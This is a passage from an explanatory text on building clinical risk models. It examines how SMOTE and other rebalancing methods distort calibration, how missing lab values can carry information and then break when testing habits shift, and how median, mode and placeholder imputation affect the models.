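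Other models show the same bias. Carriero and colleagues also predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in Boston, and every model trained with a correction for class imbalance overestimated the risk.

### A stroke model with and without SMOTE

When the outcome of interest is the common one, rebalancing makes the model underestimate it. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, for example, Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) predicted which stroke patients would reach hospital more than 4.5 hours after their symptoms began. They trained their models on 1,377 patients at one hospital in Kashgar, China, and tested them on 1,015 at another. Because 81% of patients at the first hospital and 83% at the second arrived late, they used SMOTE to create synthetic patients who had arrived on time.

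With SMOTE, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.180 at the second hospital, compared with 0.122 without it (lower is better). Giving every patient the same 83% risk would have scored 0.140, which is better than the SMOTE model. AUROC was also slightly lower with SMOTE, at 0.756 against 0.774.

These models used 19 columns that the researchers had selected. With those columns, SMOTE worsened the Brier score of all eight methods they tried, although it raised AUROC for three. With all 36 columns, however, SMOTE improved logistic regression's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.125.

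SMOTE did help the model recognise the patients who arrived on time. At a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression identified 65% of them with SMOTE and only 15% without. But its AUROC was higher without SMOTE, so raising the threshold would probably have closed most of that gap.

*Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reports similar damage when the positive class is rare. In a dataset where 11% of people had the disease, SMOTE worsened the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.076 to 0.130. Predicting an 11% risk for everyone would have scored better, at about 0.10.

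### Repairing the probabilities

Designers who have resampled their training data can often correct the predicted probabilities afterwards. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, prior correction, which shifts all the log-odds by one constant, brought the median calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly every case. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, Piccininni and colleagues proposed a correction for randomly resampled data and found that calibration was very poor without it.

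SMOTE is harder to correct because its synthetic patients lie between real ones, and so vary less than a random sample of real patients would. In *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, Blagus and Lusa (2013) show that when there are many columns, the synthetic cases have about two-thirds of the variance of the real ones. The rare class then looks more compact than it is, and the model's scores can become too extreme as well as too high. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't fix scores that are too extreme. Liu (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that prior correction repaired undersampled models but not those trained with SMOTE.

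Liu had more success with Platt scaling, which uses held-out data to fit a curve from scores to observed outcomes. Across five datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE, and 0.021 with SMOTE followed by Platt scaling. SMOTE alone raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 with Platt scaling, which left less data for training the classifier. Liu didn't apply Platt scaling to the models trained on unaltered data, so the results don't show that SMOTE contributed to the improved calibration.

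The same experiments suggest that the choice of method matters. Class weighting increased the calibration gap only to 0.058, while undersampling increased it to 0.186. The worst case was a dataset with 34 positive cases among 2,417, where undersampling increased the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 rows. Prior shift could also explain it, since a model trained on a 50/50 split with little information to separate the classes will give scores near 50% when the true rate is 1.4%.

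### Where rebalancing helps

Rebalancing most clearly helps nearest-neighbour classifiers, which score a patient by the classes of the most similar training patients. With five neighbours, only six scores are possible. At 3% prevalence, most patients have no deteriorating patient among their five neighbours, so they all score zero and no threshold can separate them. Adding synthetic deteriorating patients near the real ones can spread these scores out.

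In Blagus and Lusa's simulations with five columns, SMOTE made nearest-neighbour classifiers less biased towards the common class and improved their overall accuracy. With 1,000 columns, it made them assign most new cases to the rare class, because synthetic cases are partial averages of real ones and so tend to be closer to any new case than the real ones are. Selecting 40 columns before applying SMOTE solved this problem and also raised AUROC.

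Other weak learners can benefit too. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, covering 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900. These are substantial gains in ranking, which changing the threshold could not produce. But the benchmark didn't include strong tree ensembles, most of which gained little or nothing in the later tests.

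Vandewiele and colleagues found more modest gains when they rebuilt eleven preterm-birth models and oversampled correctly, after setting the test data apart. AUROC rose in all eleven, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points. The largest increase was from 49.5% to 60.8%, for a support vector machine with SMOTE. Adjusting the number of synthetic cases, instead of balancing the classes, added as much as 6 points more. They explain that a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on how densely each class is packed near the boundary, so equal class sizes are not necessarily best.

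These gains are encouraging but uncertain. Most of the models started close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the dataset has only 38 preterm births. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data to test single columns, AUROC typically varied by 4 or 5 points, more than many of the improvements. All eleven models also used the same recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate studies would be.

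Rebalancing can also be harmless when a hospital uses the scores only to rank patients and chooses its threshold on data with the natural class balance. For example, the ward alert eCARTv5 was trained on data split evenly between the two classes. A score of 93 does not mean a 93% risk, since only 9% of alarms at that threshold were true, but a hospital can still use the scores to decide which patients to check first.

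## What a missing value tells the model

Doctors in the invented hospital mostly order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so a missing value often means that no doctor was worried. A model can learn from whether the value is missing without using any test results. This can greatly improve its measured performance, but the gain lasts only as long as doctors keep ordering the test for the same reasons.

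### Three ways for a value to go missing

Statisticians usually distinguish three mechanisms, following work by Donald Rubin in 1976.

A value is missing completely at random if the chance that it is missing does not depend on the patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result. If this happened to one lactate result in fifty among the 10,000 stays, the hospital would lose some information, but the results it kept would be a fair sample of all those it measured.

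The second mechanism is confusingly called "missing at random". The chance that a value is missing may depend on recorded facts, but among patients who share those facts it does not depend on the value itself. Suppose nurses test lactate in everyone whose heart rate is above 110 and in a random tenth of the others. Heart rate is in the table, and patients with the same heart rate have the same range of lactate levels whether or not a nurse tested them. The recorded fact could also be the time of day. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* examined people tested for respiratory viruses and found that laboratories measured several other blood markers more often outside routine hours, although the share of positive virus tests hardly changed.

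A value is missing not at random if the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself, even among patients who look alike in the table. For example, a doctor orders a lactate test because a patient's skin is cold and mottled, which no column records. Such patients tend to have high lactate, so the missing values are lower, on average, than the recorded values of patients with the same age and heart rate. The table alone cannot show whether this is happening, because checking would require the missing values.

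### Informative missingness

Unlike those mechanisms, which concern the link between a gap and the missing value, informative missingness is a link between a gap and the outcome. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) defines it as P(M | Y) ≠ P(M), where M records whether the value is missing and Y is the outcome. This means that gaps are more common in one class than in the other.

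*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which missingness is informative only if it changes the risk for patients whose recorded values are the same. Patients with slower hearts probably deteriorate less often, so under the heart-rate protocol, missing lactates would be more common among those who stay well. That meets the first definition but not the stricter one, because a missing lactate would add no information for a model that already has the heart rate.

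Data can be missing at random and still be informative. In an example from Catoire and colleagues, a model predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A badly injured patient may be unable to say, so severe injury is more likely when the answer is blank. Whether the answer is blank depends on the outcome, which is recorded in the training data, and need not depend on whether the patient takes blood thinners. Data can also be missing not at random and be uninformative. If the invented hospital's clerks write "Unknown" mainly for patients transferred from elsewhere, whether admission source is missing depends on the source itself. But if transferred patients deteriorate no more often than others, a missing source doesn't help predict deterioration.

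### A rule that uses no results

Suppose doctors in the invented hospital measured lactate in 279 of the 300 patients who deteriorated (93%) and in 1,940 of the other 9,700 (20%). A rule that flags every patient whose lactate was measured, whatever the result, then has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80%. Its balanced accuracy is 86.5%, compared with 77.5% for Model A.

Of the 2,219 flagged patients, 12.6% deteriorated, compared with 0.3% of the 7,781 who were not flagged. Whether the test was ordered is enough by itself to separate patients into two groups whose risks differ by a factor of about 47.

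Balanced accuracy makes the rule look better than it is, because 1,940 false alarms are a lot to accept for 99 more true ones. At a threshold of 10%, the rule's net benefit is 0.0063, half of Model A's 0.0126. Still, adding a column for lactate orders to Model A would probably improve most of its measures.

Now suppose the hospital changes its testing policy. Patients are as sick as before, and the rule is the same.

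| Lactate testing | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% of those who deteriorate, 20% of the rest | 2,219 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% | 12.6% |
| 93% of those who deteriorate, 40% of the rest | 4,159 | 93% | 60% | 76.5% | 6.7% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 3% |

Once the hospital tests everyone, the rule flags everyone and is useless. Its balanced accuracy falls below Model A's long before that, when tests double among patients who stay well.

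### How strong the link is in real records

The invented percentages are close to real ones. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the vendor, studied a commercial early-warning score that predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within six hours. Of the 6,039 encounters in their data, all from a South Korean hospital, 217 ended in such an event. Lactate was missing in 83.3% of the encounters without an event and 7.4% of those with one. For blood pH, the figures were 82.7% and 6.9%. On these patients, the lactate-order rule would have had a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 17%.

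Part of this contrast may reflect which ward the patient was on more than a doctor's worry about that patient. About 64% of the encounters were in obstetrics and gynaecology, but 207 of the 217 events were in internal medicine. Flagging everyone in internal medicine would have given a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 66%. If doctors on the obstetric wards rarely order lactate, as seems likely, a missing lactate value partly indicates the patient's department.

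Sim and colleagues also tested directly whether knowing that doctors had ordered laboratory tests improves prediction, even without the results. They trained one model on age and five vital signs, then another with a flag for the order added. The flag raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. The gain is modest given the large difference in testing, perhaps because doctors order tests partly in response to abnormal vital signs, which the first model already had.

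Surgical records show a similar pattern. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* (Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues, 2025) analysed 64,978 operations at a Swiss hospital, about 19% of which were followed by a bacterial infection. By the seventh day after surgery, the odds that doctors ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were 6.06 times as high for patients with an infection, after controlling for facts known before and during surgery. At that ratio, if doctors tested half of the uninfected patients that day, they would test about 86% of the infected ones. In one of the paper's models for the first day after surgery, the most important column was whether anyone had requested a creatinine test, which measures kidney function.

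Guillen-Ramirez and colleagues took the odds ratios as evidence that the results were missing not at random. A link between missing results and infection shows that the missingness is informative, but it isn't direct evidence about the unmeasured protein levels. The seventh-day figure also needs careful interpretation. Infections were identified from discharge diagnoses, which don't show when they began, so some of the seventh-day tests may have been follow-up for infections that doctors had already found.

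*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. The timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 tests where the two could be compared.

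Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely draw blood at 4 am from someone who seems well. But a test order isn't always a bad sign. Agniel and colleagues found 22 tests associated with better survival, including some that doctors typically order at routine checkups, so a missing value for one of those tests would suggest higher risk.

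Sicker patients also have fuller records in general. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients in the year before an anaesthetic. Those with a life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, after adjustment for age, procedure and other factors. A designer who drops incomplete rows will therefore tend to keep the sicker patients. In the invented hospital, dropping every stay without a lactate result would raise the prevalence from 3% to 12.6%.

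The number of tests a patient has and the time they span can help predict complications, even without the results. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that used laboratory results from 3,905 cancer patients to predict new complications over two years, with an average AUROC of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned reached 0.649, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share due to the results, since a sick patient has both more tests and worse values. However, shuffling which result belonged to which test cut the full model's AUROC to 0.57, so it did depend heavily on the results.

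### The case for using it

Many researchers see a missing value as information that a model should use. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 methods papers, 24 of which captured this information in added columns, such as a missing indicator or a count of measurements. A missing indicator for lactate would be 1 for the 71-year-old patient, who has no lactate result, and 0 for a patient who has one. Researchers can also train a separate model for each pattern of gaps, though ten columns with gaps can produce 1,024 patterns. Without an indicator, a flexible model may still detect the gaps, because it can learn to recognise a value used to fill many cells.

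Catoire and colleagues explain the gain by separating two risks that a model might estimate:

P(Y | recorded values) and P(Y | recorded values, pattern of gaps)

For the 71-year-old, the first risk is the risk among all patients of that age with the same heart rate and admission source, while the second includes only those whose doctors saw no need for a lactate test. The second uses more information, so its best possible estimate can't be less accurate on average than that of the first, provided the pattern of missing values keeps its meaning. In the simulations, the second was more accurate in all three scenarios where the two risks differed, and methods with missing indicators came very close to the best possible error.

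The argument for using missingness in practice has three premises: missingness is really linked to the outcome, the hospital knows the value is missing when it makes the prediction, and the link will last.

Hospital records support the first premise well, but not for every outcome. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) predicted catheter-related bloodstream infections, and its three methods performed about equally well with or without indicators. *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels* (2026) concludes from simulations that indicators and separate models are generally unlikely to suit prediction. Those simulations were deliberately extreme, and the problems are worst when some patterns of gaps have few patients or events. Catoire and colleagues had an easier case, with gaps in only one column and 1,000 training rows. A designer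 with dozens of incomplete columns and 600 cases of deterioration falls between that case and the simulations, and should compare the model with and without indicators.

The second premise fails if a column includes information recorded after the prediction is made. A flag for "lactate ordered during this stay" is complete only at discharge. It will include some orders placed after the patient began to deteriorate, so it leaks information about the outcome. The designer can prevent this by fixing the moment of prediction and counting only earlier orders.

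An earlier order can still come too late to be much use. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* warns that a model may only repeat a clinician's existing suspicion, which can also happen when a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders. If a doctor orders lactate because a patient looks ill, that doctor learns nothing new from an alarm triggered by the order, although a colleague might. One way to check for this is to exclude outcomes that soon follow the measurements. When Lübberstedt and colleagues excluded complications recorded within 90 days, AUROC fell by no more than 0.062 for any of their eight outcome groups, so tests done to confirm a diagnosis could explain only part of the performance.

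### When testing habits change

The third premise is the weakest. The association between ordering a medical test and the outcome comes from doctors' habits, which differ between hospitals and change over time. A test set drawn at random from the same hospital and years can't reveal the problem, because the same habits produced both the training and test rows.

An administrative change can alter what the presence or absence of a value means. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* describes nurses who must start ticking a box for every routine check because managers use it to judge their work. Before the change, a tick might have meant that a nurse was concerned about the patient, but afterwards it means very little.

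Introducing a model can change which tests doctors order and which values staff record. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this "the curse of knowing". If doctors learn that a lactate order raises a patient's score, some may order the test to get attention for a patient, and others may avoid it to prevent an alarm. Sisk and colleagues point out that staff are also more likely to collect a value once a model requires it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a high score leads to closer monitoring, which raises the next score.

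Sim and colleagues' score normally replaces a missing result with the patient's last one or, if there is none, a normal value, which suits patients whose doctors saw no reason to test. To partly simulate universal testing, they instead filled the gaps with random values near the average for tested patients, using separate averages for those with and without an event. At a sensitivity of 80%, specificity fell from 85.5% to 78.3%. This probably overstates the effect of real testing because, even among patients without an event, those whom doctors chose to test were likely sicker than the rest.

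Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study the problem mathematically. In a missingness shift, the process that creates the gaps changes while the patients and their outcomes stay the same. Their motivating case is a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many had been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records did not distinguish them from the unvaccinated. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share marked as vaccinated would rise quickly without any change in patients' health.

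They prove that a model can then do worse than no model. In a small case of their second example, the outcome is a number, Y = 3A + B + noise, and column B is −3A plus separate noise. A and both noise terms each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With both columns present, the model learns to predict 3A + B, in which the two A terms cancel. If the hospital then stops recording A and the software enters 0, the model predicts B alone, which still contains −3A. The average squared error is then 10, compared with 2 for predicting the average outcome every time.

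Missing-value indicators can help here, because they let a model use B differently when A is missing. Zhou and colleagues prove that with indicators the relationship between the inputs and the outcome stays the same after the shift, as long as gaps are completely random or depend only on columns that are always complete. Even then, the designer may have to retrain a model that was too simple or was trained on too few rows with the new pattern. Gaps in lactate results don't meet the condition if ordering the test depends on mottled skin or a doctor's unease. The guarantee therefore covers indicators that help a model choose which columns to rely on, but not those that reveal what a doctor was thinking, the kind that raised the balanced accuracy in the invented hospital.

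A designer can measure the risk before deployment. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends training a model under one measurement policy, testing it under another, and reporting results separately for each pattern of missing values. A hospital that changed its lactate protocol could train on stays from before the change and test on later ones. If performance drops little and the hospital expects its ordering habits to stay the same, it can reasonably use the missing-value flag and recheck the model regularly. A vendor selling one model to many hospitals has much less reason to assume that a missing lactate value means the same thing in all of them.

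## Median imputation

Median imputation gives 7,781 of the invented hospital's 10,000 stays the same lactate value, 1.6 millimoles per litre. The column then looks complete, although most of its entries are imputed.

The median of 1.6 comes only from patients whose doctors ordered the test, and they were sicker than the rest, so it is probably too high for most untested patients. Median imputation gives the same 1.6 to the 7,760 untested patients who stayed well and the 21 who deteriorated, and it is probably too low for some of those 21. The table given to the model does not mark which values are imputed.

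Tested patients can differ greatly from healthy ones. In the South Korean hospital that Sim and colleagues studied, patients without an event who had a C-reactive protein test averaged 2.8 milligrams per decilitre, above the upper limit of normal of 0.8. Replacing missing values with that average would give every untested patient an abnormal result. The median would be lower, because a few very high readings pull the average up.

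Imputation also changes the column's distribution. About half of the real lactate readings are below 1.6 and half above, so after imputation every value from roughly the 11th to the 89th percentile is 1.6. The median stays the same, but the standard deviation falls by about half. *TabK* describes the result as a flat plateau in the column's quantiles. Its model summarises each column by 50 evenly spaced quantiles, about 39 of which would be 1.6 here. The model can use the plateau to recognise a heavily imputed column.

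### Which models can find the gap again

Suppose the laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place. Of the 2,219 tested patients, 100 had a measured lactate of 1.6, and 8 of those deteriorated. A decision tree can isolate the imputed value by splitting at 1.55 and 1.65. The group between these thresholds contains 7,881 stays, nearly all of them untested, with 29 cases of deterioration. The tree gives this group a risk of 0.37%, close to the correct 0.27% for untested patients, so it has recovered most of the information lost through imputation.

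The 100 tested patients in that group have a real risk of 8%, but the tree also assigns them 0.37% unless another column separates them from the untested patients.

A linear model cannot isolate the imputed value of 1.6. Logistic regression multiplies lactate by a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as lactate increases. It cannot be low at 1.6 and higher at both 1.5 and 1.7. The model's scores are therefore too high for untested patients and too low for tested patients whose lactate is near 1.6.

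A missing indicator solves this by giving the gap its own weight:

log-odds = a + b × lactate + c × missing + other columns

If the indicator were the only column, c would be about −4, which divides the odds of deterioration by 53. The indicator also makes the choice of substitute irrelevant in a linear model. If the hospital filled the gaps with 1.0 instead of 1.6, training would raise c by 0.6 × b and every prediction would stay the same. (This is exact only if the designer does not penalise large weights, as many programs do by default.)

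Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, in *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data*, found a similar contrast in simulated tables where 40% of the values were missing, always the extreme ones. They compared filling gaps with the column mean to multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which predicts each missing value from the other columns. A linear model did better with MICE at every sample size, but a random forest did better with the mean, as one would expect if the forest can recognise a repeated value.

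Some tree programs don't need missing values to be filled in. When XGBoost splits patients on lactate, it tries sending those without a result to either side and keeps the option that fits the training data best. *Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) reports that, with half of the values missing and no missingness indicators, this worked better for XGBoost than any imputation method tested.

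### Filling gaps for estimation and for prediction

Many imputation methods come from statistics, where the usual aim is to estimate quantities such as the average lactate of all patients or how steeply it rises with age. The filled values must then resemble the missing ones. Median imputation does this badly, since it would probably make the hospital's average lactate too high and would certainly understate how much patients vary. MICE, a common remedy, adds random variation to its predictions and produces several completed tables, so researchers can see how much their estimates depend on the filled values. It normally assumes that the data are missing at random.

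The aim of prediction is the best estimate of risk from what the hospital knows, including which values are missing. Bertsimas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a column is 0 or 1 equally often, the outcome always equals the column, and the value is missing whenever it is 1. Estimation is hopeless because every recorded value is 0, but a model can still predict the outcome perfectly because a blank always means 1. Filling the blanks with the mean, median or most common recorded value, all of which are 0, makes the column constant and therefore useless.

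They also prove what a model will predict after imputation if it has unlimited data and is flexible enough to learn any pattern. For a patient whose lactate in the table is 1.6, the answer is

predicted risk = α × risk if lactate is missing + (1 − α) × risk if lactate really is 1.6

Here α is the share of patients whose value was really missing, among those who have 1.6 in the table and are alike in the other columns. In the invented hospital, ignoring the other columns, α is 7,781/7,881, or 98.7%, and the formula gives 0.37%, the same as the tree.

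This is the best possible prediction only if α is 1 or the two risks are equal. For prediction, a substitute is therefore good if the model can distinguish it from observed values, even if it is a poor guess at the hidden value. Bertsimas and colleagues summarise this as "crude is good".

Any constant can mark a missing value, including the mean, zero or a number outside the possible range, because an exact measurement almost never equals it. Josse and colleagues proved this in 2019 for data missing at random. In 2021, Le Morvan and colleagues extended the result to every missingness mechanism and almost any fixed rule for filling gaps. The median works slightly less well when a laboratory rounds its results, because it usually equals a real reading. A mean of, say, 2.08 would match no reading, so the 100 patients at 1.6 could keep their 8%.

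A model trained on only a few hundred cases of deterioration may struggle to learn that the risk jumps at exactly 1.6 and changes smoothly on either side. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that missingness indicators help for this reason, since the model can use an indicator to turn the jump on or off.

### Why the most common category is a worse substitute

Categorical data usually gets mode imputation instead of median imputation, with each gap filled by the most common category. *CT Open* uses mode imputation for its clinical trials.

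Suppose the clerks in the invented hospital had left admission source blank for 500 patients, 50 of whom deteriorated (10%). Another 6,000 patients were emergency admissions, of whom 180 deteriorated (3%). Mode imputation merges the two groups into 6,500 "emergency" patients with a risk of 3.5%. Here α is only 7.7%, and more data would not raise it. A model can no longer use admission source to separate the groups, so even the most flexible model will underestimate the risk for the patients with blanks unless other columns identify them. A separate "missing" category avoids the problem because it contains no patients whose admission source was recorded.

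Bertsimas and colleagues tested both options. In fully simulated data, mode imputation lowered performance by 0.07 to 0.13 on average, measured by AUROC for classes and by R² (the share of variation a model explains) for numerical outcomes. With real tables and real missing values but simulated outcomes, the loss was about 0.03. On 34 datasets where the outcomes were also real, they found no significant difference. The theory is sound, but in many real tables the missing values in categorical columns may be too few or too uninformative for the choice to matter.

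In *No Imputation without Representation*, Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis (2022) one-hot encoded the categories first, then filled the blanks in each 0/1 column with that column's mean. In the invented hospital, a patient with a blank would get 0.63 in the emergency column, a value that no recorded patient has. This gave a better AUROC than mode imputation for some classifiers when missing-value indicators were left out, but made little difference when they were included.

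### Comparisons of imputation methods

Lenz and colleagues' main experiment used twenty real datasets of 155 to 76,000 rows, with between 0.3% and 43% of their values naturally missing. The researchers filled the gaps in three ways: with the mean or mode, with values from the five most similar rows, and with repeated predictions from the other columns. They then trained 13 kinds of classifier on each version, with and without missing indicators.

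Indicators generally improved AUROC. The evidence was strong for nearest-neighbour classifiers and a neural network but weak for gradient boosting with mean imputation, which fits the idea that trees can often split on the repeated value without an indicator. By that reasoning, logistic regression should have gained the most, but its improvement was not quite statistically significant either (p = 0.08). With indicators, neither of the more elaborate imputation methods did significantly better than using the mean and mode.

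Le Morvan and Varoquaux measured how much predictions improve when missing values are imputed more accurately. They took 19 datasets with numerical outcomes, deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, and filled the gaps using four methods of varying quality. Because they knew the deleted values, they could measure how well each method recovered them. They then trained three kinds of model and compared the accuracy of the imputation with the accuracy of the models' predictions.

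Better imputation improved prediction, but the gains in prediction were typically a tenth of the gains in imputation or less. For XGBoost, raising the R² of the filled values by 0.3, roughly the difference between the worst imputation method and the best, raised the R² of the predictions by about 0.0075. The most elaborate combination, XGBoost with missForest and indicators, came first on 4 of the 19 datasets.

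Random deletion favours complex imputation, because the recorded values are representative of the missing ones. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux instead made high values more likely to be missing, better imputation helped even less. Without indicators showing which values were missing, it made XGBoost's predictions slightly worse on average, probably because filling gaps with the mean had let the model detect them.

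Missing-value indicators helped even when the gaps were random and so had no link to the outcome. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the indicators within each row, which preserved the number of gaps but not their positions. The shuffled indicators made predictions worse for the two neural networks and made no difference for XGBoost. Marking which values are imputed therefore seems useful in itself, perhaps because a model can then rely less on them.

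Most of these experiments used the mean instead of the median. The choice probably matters little on average, since both methods replace missing values with a constant.

### An early-warning score with different substitutes

Results can be very different if the value substituted for missing data changes after training. Sim and colleagues left their trained early-warning score unchanged and altered only its input data.

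| Data given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All recorded results, with gaps filled by earlier or normal values | 0.918 |
| Age and five vital signs only, with normal values for everything else | 0.896 |
| All recorded results, with gaps filled by random values near the tested patients' mean | 0.883 |
| All recorded results, with gaps filled by MICE | 0.827 |

The score did worse with either of the last two substitutes than with no laboratory results at all. The random values in the third row should have helped, because they had separate averages for patients with and without an event and so contained information about the outcome. Instead, the average score of patients without an event rose from 7.7 to 10.6 (out of 100), while that of patients with an event barely changed. Many patients who had looked healthy in their records now had results like those of people whom doctors had chosen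 to test.

This does not show that normal values are the best way to fill gaps when training a new model. A model trained on median-filled data could learn that 1.6 usually means "untested", just as the existing model had presumably learned what a normal value means. But a hospital that buys a trained model must fill gaps exactly as the model's developers did, even if another method gives more realistic values.

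### What tabular foundation models do

Tabular foundation models are large models pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. They take the user's labelled training rows and the new rows together as input and make predictions without further training. They now lead many benchmarks, but they handle missing values in different ways.

*TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes a model with built-in missing indicators, which attach a 0 or 1 to each cell's value to show whether the cell was blank, so users can leave gaps as they are. The indicators are one of the changes Prior Labs made to the design of a rival model, *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model that skips imputation and reads only the measurements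 that exist. It was built for intensive-care records in which 78% to 94% of the hourly cells were empty.

Omitting missing indicators does not seem to hurt TabICLv2's performance much on average. It had the best mean rank of 21 models across the 94 biomedical datasets in *TabBioMed*, although the top ten were statistically indistinguishable. However, that average includes tables with no missing values, such as those computed from molecular structures. For a column like lactate, it would be worth adding a missing indicator to TabICLv2's input and comparing the results.

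Preprocessing can also remove gaps before a model can use them. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) replaces missing categories with −1 and other blanks with 0 before passing tables to TabPFN-2.5, an earlier version of Prior Labs' model. The −1 is still recognisable as a missing value, but a filled-in 0 looks the same as a real reading if readings can also be 0. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) fills gaps in its public datasets with the mean or mode so that every model gets the same input. This makes the comparison consistent but gives little evidence of how well the models would perform with the gaps left in.

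Other pretrained models impute missing values directly. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) discusses a tool that applies TabPFN to one column after another, and introduces a benchmark of 42 real datasets with 11 patterns of missing values. In nine of these patterns, values are missing not at random, which makes them the hardest to impute realistically.

### Is simple imputation a safe default?

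Lenz and colleagues conclude that mean and mode imputation with missing indicators is "a safe default approach". Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite two other benchmarks with similar results, one of them on large health databases. This is good evidence that the approach performs well on average, but these experiments generally drew training and test rows from the same data, so values were missing for the same reasons in both.

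In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) trained classifiers on 36 datasets with 10% or 30% of the values missing, then tested them at a different rate, between 10% and 70%. With median imputation, accuracy averaged 70% of what the classifier achieved on complete data. Mean imputation, nearest neighbours, missForest and the pretrained model TabImpute all came within about two percentage points of that figure. When the researchers changed the missingness mechanism instead of the rate, the figure for median imputation was 72%.

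Some of this loss would occur even without the mismatch, because a row with 70% of its values missing contains less information. Still, a method that Salvador and colleagues designed to learn the substitutes and the classifier together kept 82% when the rate of missing values changed. Its advantage came from large increases in that rate, and when the rate rose only from 10% to 30%, it did slightly worse than the best of the simpler methods.

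The share of missing lactate results in the invented hospital could jump from 78% to 100% if the analyser broke down. Doctors would order tests for the same patients as before, but no results would arrive, and the software would enter 1.6 for everyone. A model that had learned to treat 1.6 as a sign of an untested patient could then cut the odds for the sickest patients by a factor of about 53. The table would still look complete. A missing-value indicator would let the hospital notice the jump, though it would not correct the scores.

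Even when nothing changes, good average performance can hide the 21 untested patients who deteriorate. Suppose the hospital flags risks above 10%. If a patient starts at the average risk of 3%, the other measurements must multiply the odds by 3.6 to reach that threshold. If the model has learned that untested patients have a risk of 0.27%, those measurements must multiply the odds by 41. The better the model is at inferring which values were missing, the harder it is for these patients to trigger an alarm.

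A model that missed all 21 patients could still have a sensitivity of 93%, and those errors would lower its accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Imputing a higher lactate value might raise the scores of the 21, but it would also raise those of the 7,760 untested patients who stayed well, because lactate is blank for both groups. To tell the groups apart, the hospital would have to test more patients or find other measurements that distinguish them.

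## Placeholder values that reveal or distort the answer

Median imputation requires knowing which cells are empty, but often a clerk or a piece of software has already filled them with a placeholder such as 0, -999 or "Unknown". A model may then treat the placeholder as a real measurement. Worse, if the placeholder differs between the classes because of how someone assembled the table, the model can use it to predict the class.

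### One code, several meanings

Suppose the invented hospital adds a column for the number of months since a patient's last heart attack. A 0 in that column could mean any of the following:

- The patient had a heart attack this month (truly zero).
- The patient has never had one (not applicable).
- Nobody asked (not recorded).
- The patient declined to answer (refused).

Suppose 100 patients had a heart attack this month and 10 of them (10%) deteriorated, while 7,900 never had one and 158 of them (2%) deteriorated. If the column for months since the last heart attack contains 0 for both groups, it combines them into one group of 8,000 with a 2.1% risk, which hides the 10% risk after a recent heart attack. Imputation can't help because no cell is empty.

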